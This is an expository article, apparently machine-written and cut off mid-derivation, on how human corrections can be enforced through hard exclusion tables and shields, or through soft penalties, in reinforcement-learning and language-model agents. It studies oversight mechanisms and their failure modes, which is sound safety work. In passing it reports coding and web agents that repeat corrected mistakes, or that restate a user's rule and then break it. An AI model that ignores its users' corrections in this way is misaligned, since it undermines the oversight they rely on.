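# Excluding corrected actions outright or penalising them: how a learned policy can be kept from repeating a mistake

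## What a correction is, and two ways to act on it

In machine learning, a correction is a signal from a person that an action the system took or proposed was wrong. The person may also supply a better action. A safety driver who takes the wheel from a self-driving car gives a correction, and so does an editor who rewrites a language model's sentence. The system's designer can act on a correction in two ways. Hard exclusion makes the action impossible in the situation where it was corrected, however high its expected reward. A soft penalty lowers the action's reward or score by a finite amount, which discourages the action but still allows it.

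Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. At each step the system is in a state $s$, which describes everything about the situation that matters for the choice, and takes an action $a$. The environment returns a new state and a reward. The policy, $\pi$, is the learned rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and learning changes the policy to increase the expected total reward. In learning from human feedback, people supply some or all of the signal that the reward would otherwise provide. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that this is attractive because a trainer has to judge the behaviour accurately but need not be able to perform the task.

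### A refund without a receipt

Suppose a shop runs an assistant that handles refund requests, and a customer without a receipt asks for their money back. The assistant can approve the refund, ask for some other proof of purchase, or refuse. Its policy computes a raw score for each action: 2 for approving, 1 for asking and 0 for refusing. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the sum:

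$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, for a total of about 11.11. The assistant therefore approves with probability 0.665, asks with probability 0.245 and refuses with probability 0.090. A supervisor marks one of the approvals as wrong. The state (a refund request without a receipt) and the action (approve) now form a corrected pair, $(s, a)$.

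### Four readings of the same "no"

The supervisor may have meant that the assistant must never approve a refund without a receipt, which is the veto reading. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) built a protocol around this reading in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a learner moves through a grid with lava pits, earning a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 200 for falling into lava, and a human overseer blocks every step into the lava. When the aim is to prevent catastrophes, they block only actions that are orders of magnitude worse than the others and let the learner make ordinary mistakes. They also use blocking to speed up learning. In a simulated taxi task, the program stops the taxi from dropping a passenger anywhere but at the destination. In both cases, whoever wrote the block had already judged that the action is never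 worth taking in that state, and a bare "no" does not convey that judgement.

Or the supervisor may have meant that asking for proof would have been better. That is a comparison, and it says much less about approving. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human signal as a choice among options, which the person makes more or less in line with the reward they have in mind. If the person chooses perfectly, swapping "approve" for "ask" establishes only that

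$$r(\text{ask}) \ge r(\text{approve}).$$

Three of the six strict rankings of the three actions fit this constraint, and in one of them approving still beats refusing. If the shop's purchase records are down, so asking for proof is pointless, an assistant with that ranking should approve, but an assistant that had removed "approve" from its options would refuse.

Real supervisors make mistakes, so Jeon and colleagues assume that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward, at a rate $\beta$ that represents how reliable the person is. Suppose the learner initially thinks asking is equally likely to be worth one unit more or one unit less than approving. With $\beta = 1$, a single comparison in favour of asking raises the probability that asking is better from 0.5 to about 0.73, which is decent evidence but far from enough to rule out approving.

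Jeon and colleagues also model switching a robot off as a comparison, although it looks like the clearest veto there is. The person could have let the robot carry on but preferred it to stay where it was, so the stopped trajectory has at least as much reward as the planned one. In their introduction, the robot concludes from a panicked shutdown that its plan had a "tragically low reward". The constraint they derive does not imply this without an extra assumption about how bad things must be before people switch a robot off.

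On the label reading, the supervisor's replacement is the right answer and the assistant should copy it. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, call this kind of signal an absolute correction: a teacher takes control of a robot, and the teacher's action becomes the training target for that state. The trouble is that people often fix things only halfway. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study users who edit a language model's drafts, and they extract three training signals from one and the same edit. The edited text can serve as a label, the pair of texts as a preference for the edited version, and the amount of editing as a cost. If the user repaired the worst sentence and left the rest, the label teaches the model to reproduce a mediocre text, whereas the preference remains true. Li and colleagues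 make a complementary complaint about comparisons, which leave nearly all of a large action space unconstrained. (Their own method infers a set of acceptable actions from each correction.)

Finally, the supervisor may have meant the correction as a direction, such as "less of this". For a robot arm, Li and colleagues represent such a relative correction as a unit vector, which specifies the direction to move but not the distance. If the refund assistant chose an amount of money, "lower" would be a correction of this kind. Because it chooses among three separate actions, the equivalent correction is that approving two in three requests is too many.

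A direction can be far from a lasting judgement on an action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an experiment in which people online trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without stepping on certain cells. For two rounds the dog went straight through the forbidden cells, took a detour around them or took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so the state and action at the first step were the same in all three groups. On a scale from −50 to 50, the median feedback for that step was +24 from people whose dog had gone through the forbidden cells, −23.5 from those whose dog had already been taking the detour and −18 from those whose dog had been taking the shortest permitted route. Individual responses varied a lot, and the mean in the first group was only 9.8, but its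 difference from the other two was statistically clear.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls an action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value of what the policy currently does. In the refund case, suppose asking is worth 2, refusing 1 and approving 0. While the assistant approves nearly everything, its average is close to 0 and a refusal gets praise of about +1. Once it has learned to ask nearly every time, the average is close to 2 and the same refusal gets about −1. A program that treated this later signal as a ban would exclude the second-best action. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, supports the broader point that teachers use praise and punishment to communicate, and that a number stored for a state and an action captures only part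 of the message.

### Why exclusion presupposes a veto

Of these four readings, only the veto directly justifies hard exclusion. But one can fairly argue that a comparison is also enough if asking really is better than approving and is possible every time the situation comes up, because removing "approve" then loses nothing. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point in their survey, that with consistent feedback a learner could simply eliminate the actions that people call wrong.

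I̶n̶ ̶p̶r̶a̶c̶t̶i̶c̶e̶

 the reply holds only under conditions that often fail. The better action has to stay available, as it did not on the afternoon when the purchase records were down. A veto stands even when nothing better is on offer, while a comparison with "ask" has no force once asking is out of the question. The supervisor also has to be right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat "right" and "wrong" as direct statements about whether an action is optimal, and still warn that using them is "not a trivial matter of pruning actions", because feedback is sparse and sometimes inconsistent. They assume that each signal is correct with probability $C$. If $\Delta$ is the number of "right" signals minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

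$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C = 0.8$, one "wrong" lowers this to 0.2, two to about 0.06 and three to about 0.015. It never reaches zero, so anyone who turns the count into a ban has to choose a cut-off.

On the direction reading, a correction means "approve less often, but sometimes". In the standard formalism, some policy that always takes the same action in a given state is optimal, so this reading makes sense only if the assistant's description of the state leaves something out. For example, the supervisor may be able to see that some customers have shopped there for years, while the assistant cannot. Excluding "approve" would then deny approval to those customers because of a mistake the assistant made with new ones.

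Corrections also differ in how long they are meant to apply. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies corrections as feedback on an observed instance, and "never" is a generalisation from that instance. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a layer for coding agents that tries to determine whether a user's correction expresses a lasting requirement or concerns only the current task, and stores only the lasting ones as rules. A simpler remedy would be to give the supervisor two buttons, "never" and "not this time". Jeon and colleagues observe that when people can choose among kinds of feedback, their choice is also evidence about what they want.

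### The two responses, defined

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) defines an exclusion at the moment of action. A permitted action keeps the value $x$ that the policy attaches to it, and every other action gets $-\infty$. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, excluding "approve" leaves the refund assistant with probabilities of 0 for approving, 0.731 for asking and 0.269 for refusing. Asking is still $e$ times as likely as refusing.

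A soft penalty replaces $x$ with $x - \lambda$ for some finite $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 3$, the score for approving falls from 2 to −1, and the probabilities become 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, so the assistant now approves about one request in eleven. Suppose further training raises the unpenalised score for approving to 7, perhaps because happy customers leave good ratings that feed into the reward. With the same penalty, the probability of approval rises to about 0.94, while under the exclusion it stays at 0.

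Excluding an action prevents its consequences as well as giving the learner feedback. If the program blocks a refund, the customer does not get the money, as they would if the assistant issued the refund and then received a large negative reward. Zhang and colleagues note that one can view blocking an action as strong negative feedback, which is a reasonable description of what the learner receives but leaves out this difference for the customer.

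### Objective, parameters and executed action

A correction can change three things in a learning system: the objective, which is the quantity that training tries to maximise; the learned parameters, which are the numbers the policy uses to compute its scores; and the executed action, which is the one that reaches the environment. The protocol of Abel and colleagues changes the executed action and the objective. When the learner attempts a catastrophic action, the program blocks it and stores the state-action pair in a table, so that it can block the next attempt without a human. It also gives the learner an extremely negative reward. The block supports the claim that the learner never executes a listed pair, even without the negative reward.

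Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared the places where feedback can act. They trained a model of one person's approval and disapproval and fed its output into the same learning algorithm in different ways. Reward shaping added the output to the reward. Action biasing added it to the action values only when the agent chose an action, leaving the learning update unchanged. On two standard control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart, the methods that acted only on the choice performed better. Reward shaping, even at its best setting, made no significant difference on the pole task. The study measured task reward, not repeated mistakes, so its results do not rank the methods for safety, but they show that the place matters even when the feedback is identical. Action biasing adds a finite number,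 so it is a soft method even though it acts at execution, which means that where a correction acts and how strongly it acts are separate design choices.

A change in the objective affects behaviour only through training, which can weaken its effect. *TAP* (2026) describes this happening with GRPO, a method that samples a group of attempts at a task and scores each one relative to the rest. When the researchers multiplied the penalty for violations by 4 and by 8, most of the risky episodes still ended in a violation. This is because GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's spread, and a bigger penalty increases both. If one attempt in a group of eight commits a violation and the other seven earn equal rewards, the violating attempt scores $-\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$ whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000.

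Changing the parameters affects the choice of action more directly, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant won't repeat the mistake. The softmax gives any action with a finite score a positive probability, so an assistant that samples its actions can approve the refund again, however low the score for approval. The same parameters also score everything else the assistant does, so later training on other tasks can undo the change.

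With a language model, a developer can also put the correction into the text the model reads, without changing its parameters. Zhou and colleagues tested this with six models on 19 coding tasks drawn from real cases in which users had corrected an agent. Without any reminder, the models complied with 31.6% of the users' preferences. Compliance rose to 42.5% with a memory system that retrieved past corrections, and to 55.0% when the text included all the rules. Some agents repeated the rule in their plan and then broke it. Adding checks on the agent's behaviour during execution raised compliance to 70.1%.

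Conversely, blocking an action at the point of execution does not change the learned policy. If "approve" is blocked this way, the refund assistant's scores stay at 2, 1 and 0, and it still proposes approval for two requests in three. If someone removes the block, approvals return to the old rate.

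## Excluding a corrected action: the mechanism and its guarantee

Hard exclusion takes very little machinery: a table $T$ of corrected pairs, and a program that consults it whenever the system is about to act. In the refund shop, the supervisor's "no" adds the pair (request without a receipt, approve) to the table. When the next customer without a receipt writes in, the program looks up the state and strikes out every action listed with it. The remaining actions form the allowed set,

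$$A_T(s) = \{a : (s,a) \notin T\},$$

which here contains asking and refusing. The program sets the probability of approving to zero and divides the other two, 0.245 and 0.090, by their sum, 0.335, so that they add up to one again:

$$\pi_T(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in A_T(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in A_T(s), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The result is 0.731 for asking and 0.269 for refusing, the same as with a score of $-\infty$ for approving. If the table excludes every action, nothing is left to divide, so the program executes a fallback action, such as passing the customer to a member of staff.

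*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022), the main study of this mechanism, uses the same formula and switches to the fallback when the table allows no action. This leaves a small gap. If a policy puts all its probability on a blocked action, the sum over allowed actions is zero even though allowed actions exist. A softmax never does this in exact arithmetic, but computers round very small probabilities down to zero. Setting the blocked scores to $-\infty$ before the softmax avoids the problem, because the softmax then divides the probability among only the allowed actions.

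There are other ways to get a permitted action from the policy. In a follow-up paper, *A Rule-Based Shield*, Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022) mention drawing actions repeatedly until a permitted one comes up. This gives the same probabilities as the formula, and the refund assistant would need about three draws on average. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) distinguish between shields that give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses and shields that overwrite an unsafe choice afterwards. Overwriting is easier to add to an existing system but can produce different behaviour. If the program replaced every attempted approval with "ask", the assistant would ask with probability 0.910 and refuse with probability 0.090.

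When Abel and colleagues block an action, they execute nothing, leave the learner in the same state and ask it for another action. A learner that always chose its highest-valued action and never updated its values would propose the blocked action forever. The negative reward that comes with the block prevents this by changing those values.

### Proving that a mistake cannot recur

The never-repeat guarantee is that once the supervisor corrects the pair $(s, a)$, the system never executes $a$ in state $s$ again. It holds because the lookup finds the pair in the table whenever the system returns to $s$. If some action is still allowed there, the mask gives $a$ probability zero. If no action is allowed, the program executes the fallback, which is not $a$.

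This argument holds regardless of the reward, the training algorithm or the quality of the policy. Balogh relies on the same property for a veto at execution, which limits an agent to permitted actions no matter how much its own reward favours the others.

The argument does depend on four premises, and real systems can violate each of them.

The program must compute the same lookup key every time the same state occurs. If two different states share a key, the table blocks the action in both, which may block an acceptable action but never lets a corrected one through. If one state can produce two keys, the table can fail to block the corrected action. For example, if a clerk logs the same request as "no receipt" on Monday and "receipt lost" on Tuesday, a refund blocked on Monday would go through on Tuesday. Delay can cause the same failure, because the state may have changed by the time the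 observation arrives. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends classical shields to handle delayed observations.

The guarantee also requires the table to keep every entry. To save memory, Shperberg, Liu and Stone suggest deleting mistakes that agents rarely encounter, reasoning that a better policy will not repeat many of its early mistakes. That may be sensible, but for every deleted pair it replaces the guarantee with a prediction that the policy will not repeat the mistake. It also fits poorly with their own motivation, a world where many dangerous events are individually rare.

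Web agents built on language models can also repeat mistakes after being corrected. In *AMBER*, Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained some agents to rewrite a compact memory at each step and others to add new notes without changing the old ones. The rewriting agents deleted corrective feedback and then repeated their errors. The append-only agents lost less information and repeated fewer errors, but they still repeated some. This is unsurprising, because a note in the agent's text informs its next choice without restricting it.

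The mask therefore has to act at execution, on every route by which an action can reach the environment. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) shows how much memory helps without a mask. Across 185 earlier agent mistakes, storing lessons raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three later encounters from 9.7% to 18.9%. The remaining 81% are not necessarily all repetitions, since an agent can fail a task in a new way, but a stored lesson does not rule out a repetition. A check at execution also fails if it cannot recognise the violation. Zhou and colleagues built a layer for coding agents that can reject proposed actions, yet violation rates in their main tests still ranged from 12.6% to 68.8%. Some of its rules rely on a language model's judgement, and others have no automatic check. It also learns rules in the background, so a new rule takes effect only in a later turn.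 For any such system, the guarantee starts when the pair enters the table, which may be some time after the person objects.

Finally, the fallback must not itself be a corrected action. Handing over to a person meets this condition, and so does doing nothing, unless someone has corrected doing nothing in that state. The driving experiments in *A Rule-Based Shield* did not meet it, because the fallback picked at random among the unsafe actions when the rules excluded every action. With that fallback, the guarantee holds only in states where at least one action is still allowed, although the paper describes its method as guaranteed never to repeat a mistake.

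### How many corrections the table can need

The same reasoning limits how often a person has to step in. Each correction adds a new pair to the table, because the program already blocks the old ones by itself. Suppose every state $s$ has a set $A(s)$ of available actions, at least one of which is acceptable, and the supervisor never corrects an acceptable one. Then the number of corrections over the system's entire life is at most

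$$\sum_s \bigl(|A(s)| - 1\bigr).$$

For 100 states with four actions each, the limit is 300 corrections. A policy that tries all three wrong actions in every state before the right one will need all 300, so no smaller limit holds for every policy. For the refund assistant's one state, the limit is two corrections, after which only one action is left. If several agents share a table, the limit applies to the whole group, so ten agents would need at most 300 corrections between them, compared with up to 3,000 if each had its own table.

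Abel and colleagues conclude from this that the human can "retire" after the agent has attempted each catastrophic action once. But it is hard to know when that has happened. The sum limits the number of corrections but not the time between them, and a state that occurs once in 10,000 requests will take 10,000 requests on average to appear. Even if a long run without corrections shows that new mistakes have become infrequent, some may remain.

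The limit also grows very quickly as the state becomes more detailed. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe each customer, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible states, and with four actions the limit is 3,145,728 corrections, which is more than anyone will supply.

A table needs so many because it treats every state as unrelated to every other. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) discusses a theorem that assumes they are related. If a learner sees a correct answer after each question and knows that one of a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions fits all those answers, then some learning algorithm makes at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes. If the shop's refund policy is one of 1,024 candidates, an assistant using it makes at most ten mistakes, no matter how many kinds of customer there are. Some of the saving comes from the feedback, since a correct answer is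 more informative than a bare "no", but most of it comes from knowing in advance that a single rule connects the cases.

### The first mistake, and good performance

A table of past mistakes starts empty, so it cannot prevent a first mistake. A person can prevent one by reviewing actions before the system executes them. In *Trial without Error* (2017), human overseers watched agents learn to play video games and blocked catastrophic actions in advance. A comparison agent received the same penalties but was not blocked. It could not have avoided every catastrophe, because it had to try a catastrophic action to learn that the action carried a penalty. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that a learner that decides when to ask a mentor for help can approach the mentor's level of performance while asking in a shrinking fraction of steps, even where some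 mistakes are irreversible. The proof assumes local generalisation, roughly that the right behaviour in one state is informative about similar states. A table makes no such assumption, so recording one mistake does not prevent similar ones. Approving a refund for a customer with a torn receipt, for example, counts as a different pair.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the policy does its job well. For example, an assistant that refuses every refund never repeats the mistake of approving one. Exclusion does preserve the ability to learn. Könighofer and colleagues note that algorithms which converge in an ordinary environment also converge behind a shield, as long as the shield does not change. A table does change, but only a limited number of times in a finite world (300 in the example above). After the last addition, the learner faces a fixed problem, and an algorithm that converges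 from any starting point will find the best policy that the table still permits.

That policy can only be as good as the actions the supervisor has left in, so it matters whether a supervisor with imperfect knowledge can exclude bad actions without also excluding the best one.

### Pruning with imperfect knowledge

Abel and colleagues show that a helper with imperfect value estimates can exclude actions without excluding the best one, if they know how wrong their estimates might be. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward the system can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on, with rewards $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The helper has estimates $Q_H(s,a)$ of these values, each within $b$ of the truth, and excludes an action only if its estimate is more than $2b$ below the highest estimate in that state.

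This rule never excludes the best action, $a^*$. Compare it with any other action $a'$:

$$Q_H(s,a^*) \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - b \ge Q^*(s,a') - b \ge Q_H(s,a') - 2b.$$

The outer steps use the limit on the helper's error, and the middle step holds because $a^*$ really is the best action. The helper's estimate for $a^*$ is therefore never more than $2b$ below its estimate for any other action.

The rule also removes every action that is much worse than the best. If an action $a$ survives, then

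$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q_H(s,a) - b \ge Q_H(s,a^*) - 3b \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - 4b.$$

In the refund case, suppose asking is truly worth 2, refusing 1 and approving 0, and the helper estimates 1.8, 1.2 and 0.2, with an error of at most $b = 0.3$. The cut-off is $1.8 - 0.6 = 1.2$. Approving is excluded because its estimate is below the cut-off, but refusing is kept because its estimate equals it. Refusing is truly 1 unit worse than asking, which is within the guaranteed limit of 1.2.

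So far the result concerns one action at a time, followed by optimal behaviour. Abel and colleagues state it more strongly, as a limit of $4b$ on the shortfall of the learner's whole policy, and this does not follow. A learner may choose a slightly bad action at every step, and the losses then add up. Let $D$ be the largest shortfall of the policy in any state. The current step loses at most $4b$, and everything afterwards loses at most $D$, discounted by $\gamma$. Hence

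$$D \le 4b + \gamma D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \le \frac{4b}{1-\gamma}.$$

A small example reaches this larger limit. It has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. One action gives a reward of 4 each time and the other gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the rewarded action is worth 40, while taking the other one once and then behaving optimally is worth 36. A helper with $b = 1$ may estimate these values at 39 and 37. The gap between the estimates is exactly $2b$, so neither action is excluded. A learner that always takes the unrewarded action earns 0 and falls short by 40, ten times the 4 that the paper's statement allows. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortfall would be 100 times what the statement allows.

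The half of the result that matters most for corrections still holds. If the helper follows the rule in every state, an optimal policy remains available, and a learner that converges can still reach it. A supervisor without numerical estimates can apply the rule by vetoing an action only when it looks worse than the alternatives by a margin comfortably larger than the supervisor's own possible error.

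Abel and colleagues tested blocking in two simple simulations, with programs in place of human supervisors. In Catcher, a game similar to Pong, they added a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit. One agent could break the limit and learn from the penalty, while a program stopped the other from breaking it. After 400,000 actions the two performed almost equally well, but the unblocked agent's total return over the whole run was around five times worse. Blocking also sped up learning in the taxi task, where one of the two algorithms effectively solved the task within a few episodes. In Catcher the program checked every action against the speed limit and did not look up past mistakes, so the experiment is evidence for blocking in general, not for a table that starts empty.

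### LavaGrid

Shperberg, Liu and Stone start with an empty table of mistakes. Their agent faces a sequence of similar environments in which certain state-action pairs are catastrophic. These pairs are the same in every environment, but the agent doesn't know them in advance. It has to earn as much reward as possible without executing any catastrophic pair more than once. They assume that states are discrete, that the table fits in memory, and that the agent learns immediately which action was the mistake.

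The paper acknowledges that the last assumption is strong. A car may become unable to avoid a crash many steps before it hits anything. Excluding the final action before impact would then be useless, because every alternative at that point also ends in a crash. The table should instead contain the earlier pair that made the crash unavoidable. The paper suggests finding that pair by running a simulator backwards or by asking accident investigators. When a person corrects a system, that person has to find the right step and object to it.

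Mistakes can be stored in a table, a learned shield, or a hybrid of the two. A table keeps every recorded state-action pair and, if its entries are correct, never blocks a safe action, but it keeps growing. A learned shield is a classifier that predicts whether a pair is catastrophic. It has a fixed size and may recognise mistakes that nobody has made yet, but it also blocks some safe actions and misses some catastrophic ones. If a hybrid blocks every action that either part would block, the table still guarantees that no recorded mistake is repeated, but the classifier's false blocks remain.

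Another option is a Bloom filter, a compact structure that records a set without storing its members. To add a pair, the program computes several positions in a row of bits and sets each of them to 1. To look up a pair, it checks whether all of that pair's positions are 1. They always are for a stored pair, so no block is missed, but they may also be 1 by coincidence for a pair that was never stored, which produces a false block. With 300 stored pairs, 3,000 bits and seven positions per pair, the chance of a false block is about 0.8%, and the filter takes up 375 bytes. However, the program can't remove a mistaken correction by resetting its bits to 0, because other pairs may share those bits and would no longer be blocked.

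The experiments used the plain table. In LavaGrid, an agent crosses a grid to a goal, and in some episodes lava covers some of the tiles. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, while stepping into lava gives a reward of −1,000 and ends the episode. About 94% of episodes have no lava, but there are about $2 \times 10^{25}$ possible arrangements of it. The agent cannot see the lava and receives only a code for the current arrangement, with the rarest arrangements sharing a single code. LavaGrid was deliberately designed this way so that stepping on one lava tile would give the agent no information about the next, just as meeting a dog in the road doesn't help a driver predict a patch of ice. This makes LavaGrid close to ideal for a table, since a method that generalises has no pattern to use.

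They added the table to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with plain PPO and three algorithms designed for safety. One limits expected violations at each update, another adjusts the size of a penalty during training, and the third, WCSAC, guards against the worst outcomes. Over five runs, all four of the other algorithms repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes, while the agent with the table repeated none. The proof made this result almost certain, so it mainly confirms that the program works.

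The rewards are more informative. Only the agent with the table converged reliably on the best policy. Plain PPO did so in some runs but mostly learned to stand still. The authors conjecture that repeated penalties of 1,000 discouraged it from moving. This is plausible because, leaving aside the smaller rewards along the way, an agent that cannot tell dangerous grids from safe ones gains by walking only if its chance of hitting lava is below $10/1010$, or just under 1%. An agent penalised only once for each mistake has much less reason to stop walking.

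However, WCSAC avoided lava by almost never moving, and it had a lower rate of mistakes than the agent with the table, which kept making new ones. A designer who cared only about the number of accidents would have preferred WCSAC in this experiment.

The table was even more useful when agents shared it. Ten agents with a common table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group. In another test, where the goal could be in any of three corners, the agent with the table reached the best policy after 30,000 steps on average, while all the other algorithms learned to stay put. Lava is equally bad wherever the goal is, so an entry from one task remains valid in the next.

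The follow-up study tested the method in a driving simulator, where the agent observes the position, speed and heading of its own car and of the ten nearest others. With so many continuous quantities, the exact same state almost never came up twice, so the table made no difference and the agent performed just like plain PPO. The study then used general rules, which experts wrote after each new type of collision. Sharing those rules among ten agents reduced the total number of mistakes almost tenfold, about what one would expect if each type of mistake happens once per group instead of once per agent. But sharing did not noticeably speed up learning, because the agents spent most of their time learning the driving task itself. LavaGrid's tenfold gain in speed therefore does not carry over to driving.

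### Estimating danger in advance

Most other work on shields aims to block dangerous actions before anyone has tried them. In the classical approach that Könighofer and colleagues survey, the designer supplies a model of the environment and a list of unsafe states. An algorithm works backwards from those states to find every situation in which reaching one could become unavoidable, and the shield permits only actions that avoid those situations. This prevents first mistakes as well as repeated ones, but only to the extent that the model is right. A table needs no model, but it blocks only mistakes that have already been made.

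Several papers from 2026 try to get the wider coverage without a complete model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds a shield from the agent's own data and keeps updating it. To improve the shield, the agent sometimes has to explore beyond what it allows, so there is a trade-off between safety and learning. *RECREG* gives a guarantee for small, discrete environments, based on how often the agent has visited each state-action pair. The guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* works from a fixed set of past data. Its shield generally helped more in the worst 1% of runs than on average, and it helped with small datasets, where estimates of an action's value are least reliable.

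When danger is a matter of degree, a list of forbidden state-action pairs may be unable to express the safety requirement. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which action $A$ is always safe, action $B$ leads to disaster 10% of the time, and the designer accepts a total risk of 10% over four steps. The agent may then take $B$ once, at any step, but not twice. Whether $B$ is acceptable in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first, so a table works only if the state records earlier choices. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) finds that no shield in this setting can offer the strongest guarantees of both safety and the agent's freedom to act. The paper instead constructs two shields, each of which provides one of these guarantees in full and the other in a weaker form.

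## Penalising a corrected action: what a finite penalty can secure

When danger is a matter of degree, a designer may prefer to penalise a corrected action rather than exclude it. A large enough penalty can rule out a repeat if the policy always takes the action with the highest value. If the policy draws its actions at random, as the refund assistant does, a finite penalty only makes a repeat less likely.

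### Policies that take the highest value

In a single state where some actions are permitted and others are forbidden, the policy subtracts the penalty $\lambda$ from the value $x$ of each forbidden action, then takes the action with the highest value. Balogh works out how large $\lambda$ must be to ensure that this action is a permitted one, whatever the original values are. A tie between a permitted and a forbidden action counts as a failure, because the policy might choose the forbidden one.

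If every value lies between $-M$ and $M$, the penalty is guaranteed to work if and only if $\lambda > 2M$. In the worst case, a forbidden action is worth $M$ and every permitted action is worth $-M$, so the penalised value $M - \lambda$ is below $-M$ only if $\lambda$ exceeds $2M$. No other combination of values needs a larger penalty. If the refund assistant's values lie between −10 and 10, a penalty of 21 always prevents approval. A penalty of 3 fails if the value of approving exceeds that of the best alternative by more than 3.

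The range can be much wider than the individual rewards suggest. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward can reach $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$ in either direction, so only a penalty above 200 is certain to work. A designer who knows more about the alternatives can use a smaller penalty. For example, if some permitted action is always worth 3, the policy prefers a forbidden action only when that action is worth more than $3 + \lambda$ before the penalty.

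If the values have no limit, no finite penalty is enough, because the forbidden action's value may exceed the best permitted action's by more than $\lambda$. Multiplying the forbidden action's value by a small factor fails too. In Balogh's simulated world, a one-off reward above 36 overcomes a factor of 0.5, and one above 3,391 overcomes a factor of 0.01. If the value is negative, multiplying makes the forbidden action look better, since half of −4 is −2. Real rewards are never infinite, but a designer may not know their limit, especially if they come from something open-ended such as sales or customer ratings.

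A rule can exclude forbidden actions with finite scores if it also changes the values of permitted ones. Balogh shows that only $-\infty$ works if the rule leaves the permitted values unchanged and they can be any number. A forbidden action with a finite score $v$ would then win whenever every permitted action was worth $v - 1$. Let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If permitted actions get the score $1 + \sigma(x)$ and forbidden ones get $\sigma(x)$, every permitted action scores above 1 and every forbidden one below 1. Suppose approving is forbidden, and the values are 7 for approving, 1 for asking and 0 for refusing. The scores are then 0.999, 1.731 and 1.5, so the assistant asks. It would still ask if approving were worth a million, and asking still ranks above refusing, as it did before.

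This rule has a small flaw in standard double-precision arithmetic, where $\sigma(x)$ rounds to exactly 1 once $x$ passes about 37. A forbidden action worth 40 therefore ties with a permitted one worth −40. A program can avoid the tie by comparing permission first and value second.

A policy that chooses the action with the highest value makes the same choice under a mask, a penalty above $2M$ or the compressed scores. Balogh proves this for any rule that ensures the chosen action is permitted and applies the same increasing function to every permitted value. The proof assumes that the values already include the penalty when the policy chooses. If the designer adds the penalty to the reward instead, the learner has to try the action to discover it.

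### Policies that choose at random

The equivalence no longer holds when the policy samples. With the original value of 2 for approving, a refund assistant that puts the compressed scores through a softmax wrongly approves with probability 0.192, although the same rule is perfectly safe for a policy that doesn't sample.

Many systems sample because their training keeps them close to a reference policy, which is usually the policy they had before the corrections. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies agree and grows as they differ. For a single state, training with KL regularisation looks for the policy that maximises

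$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) \;-\; \tau \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

The number $\tau$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\, e^{r(b)/\tau}.$$

Solving this for $r(a)$ and substituting into the objective gives $\tau \ln Z - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Each action's probability under $\pi^*$ is its reference probability multiplied by a positive number. An action that the reference policy sometimes takes therefore keeps a positive probability under any finite penalty, and an action it never takes stays at zero whatever its reward.

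In the refund example, the reference policy approves with probability 0.665. Let $\tau = 1$, and let all three actions earn the same reward apart from a penalty $\lambda$ on approving. The odds of approving are then

$$\frac{0.665}{0.335}\, e^{-\lambda}.$$

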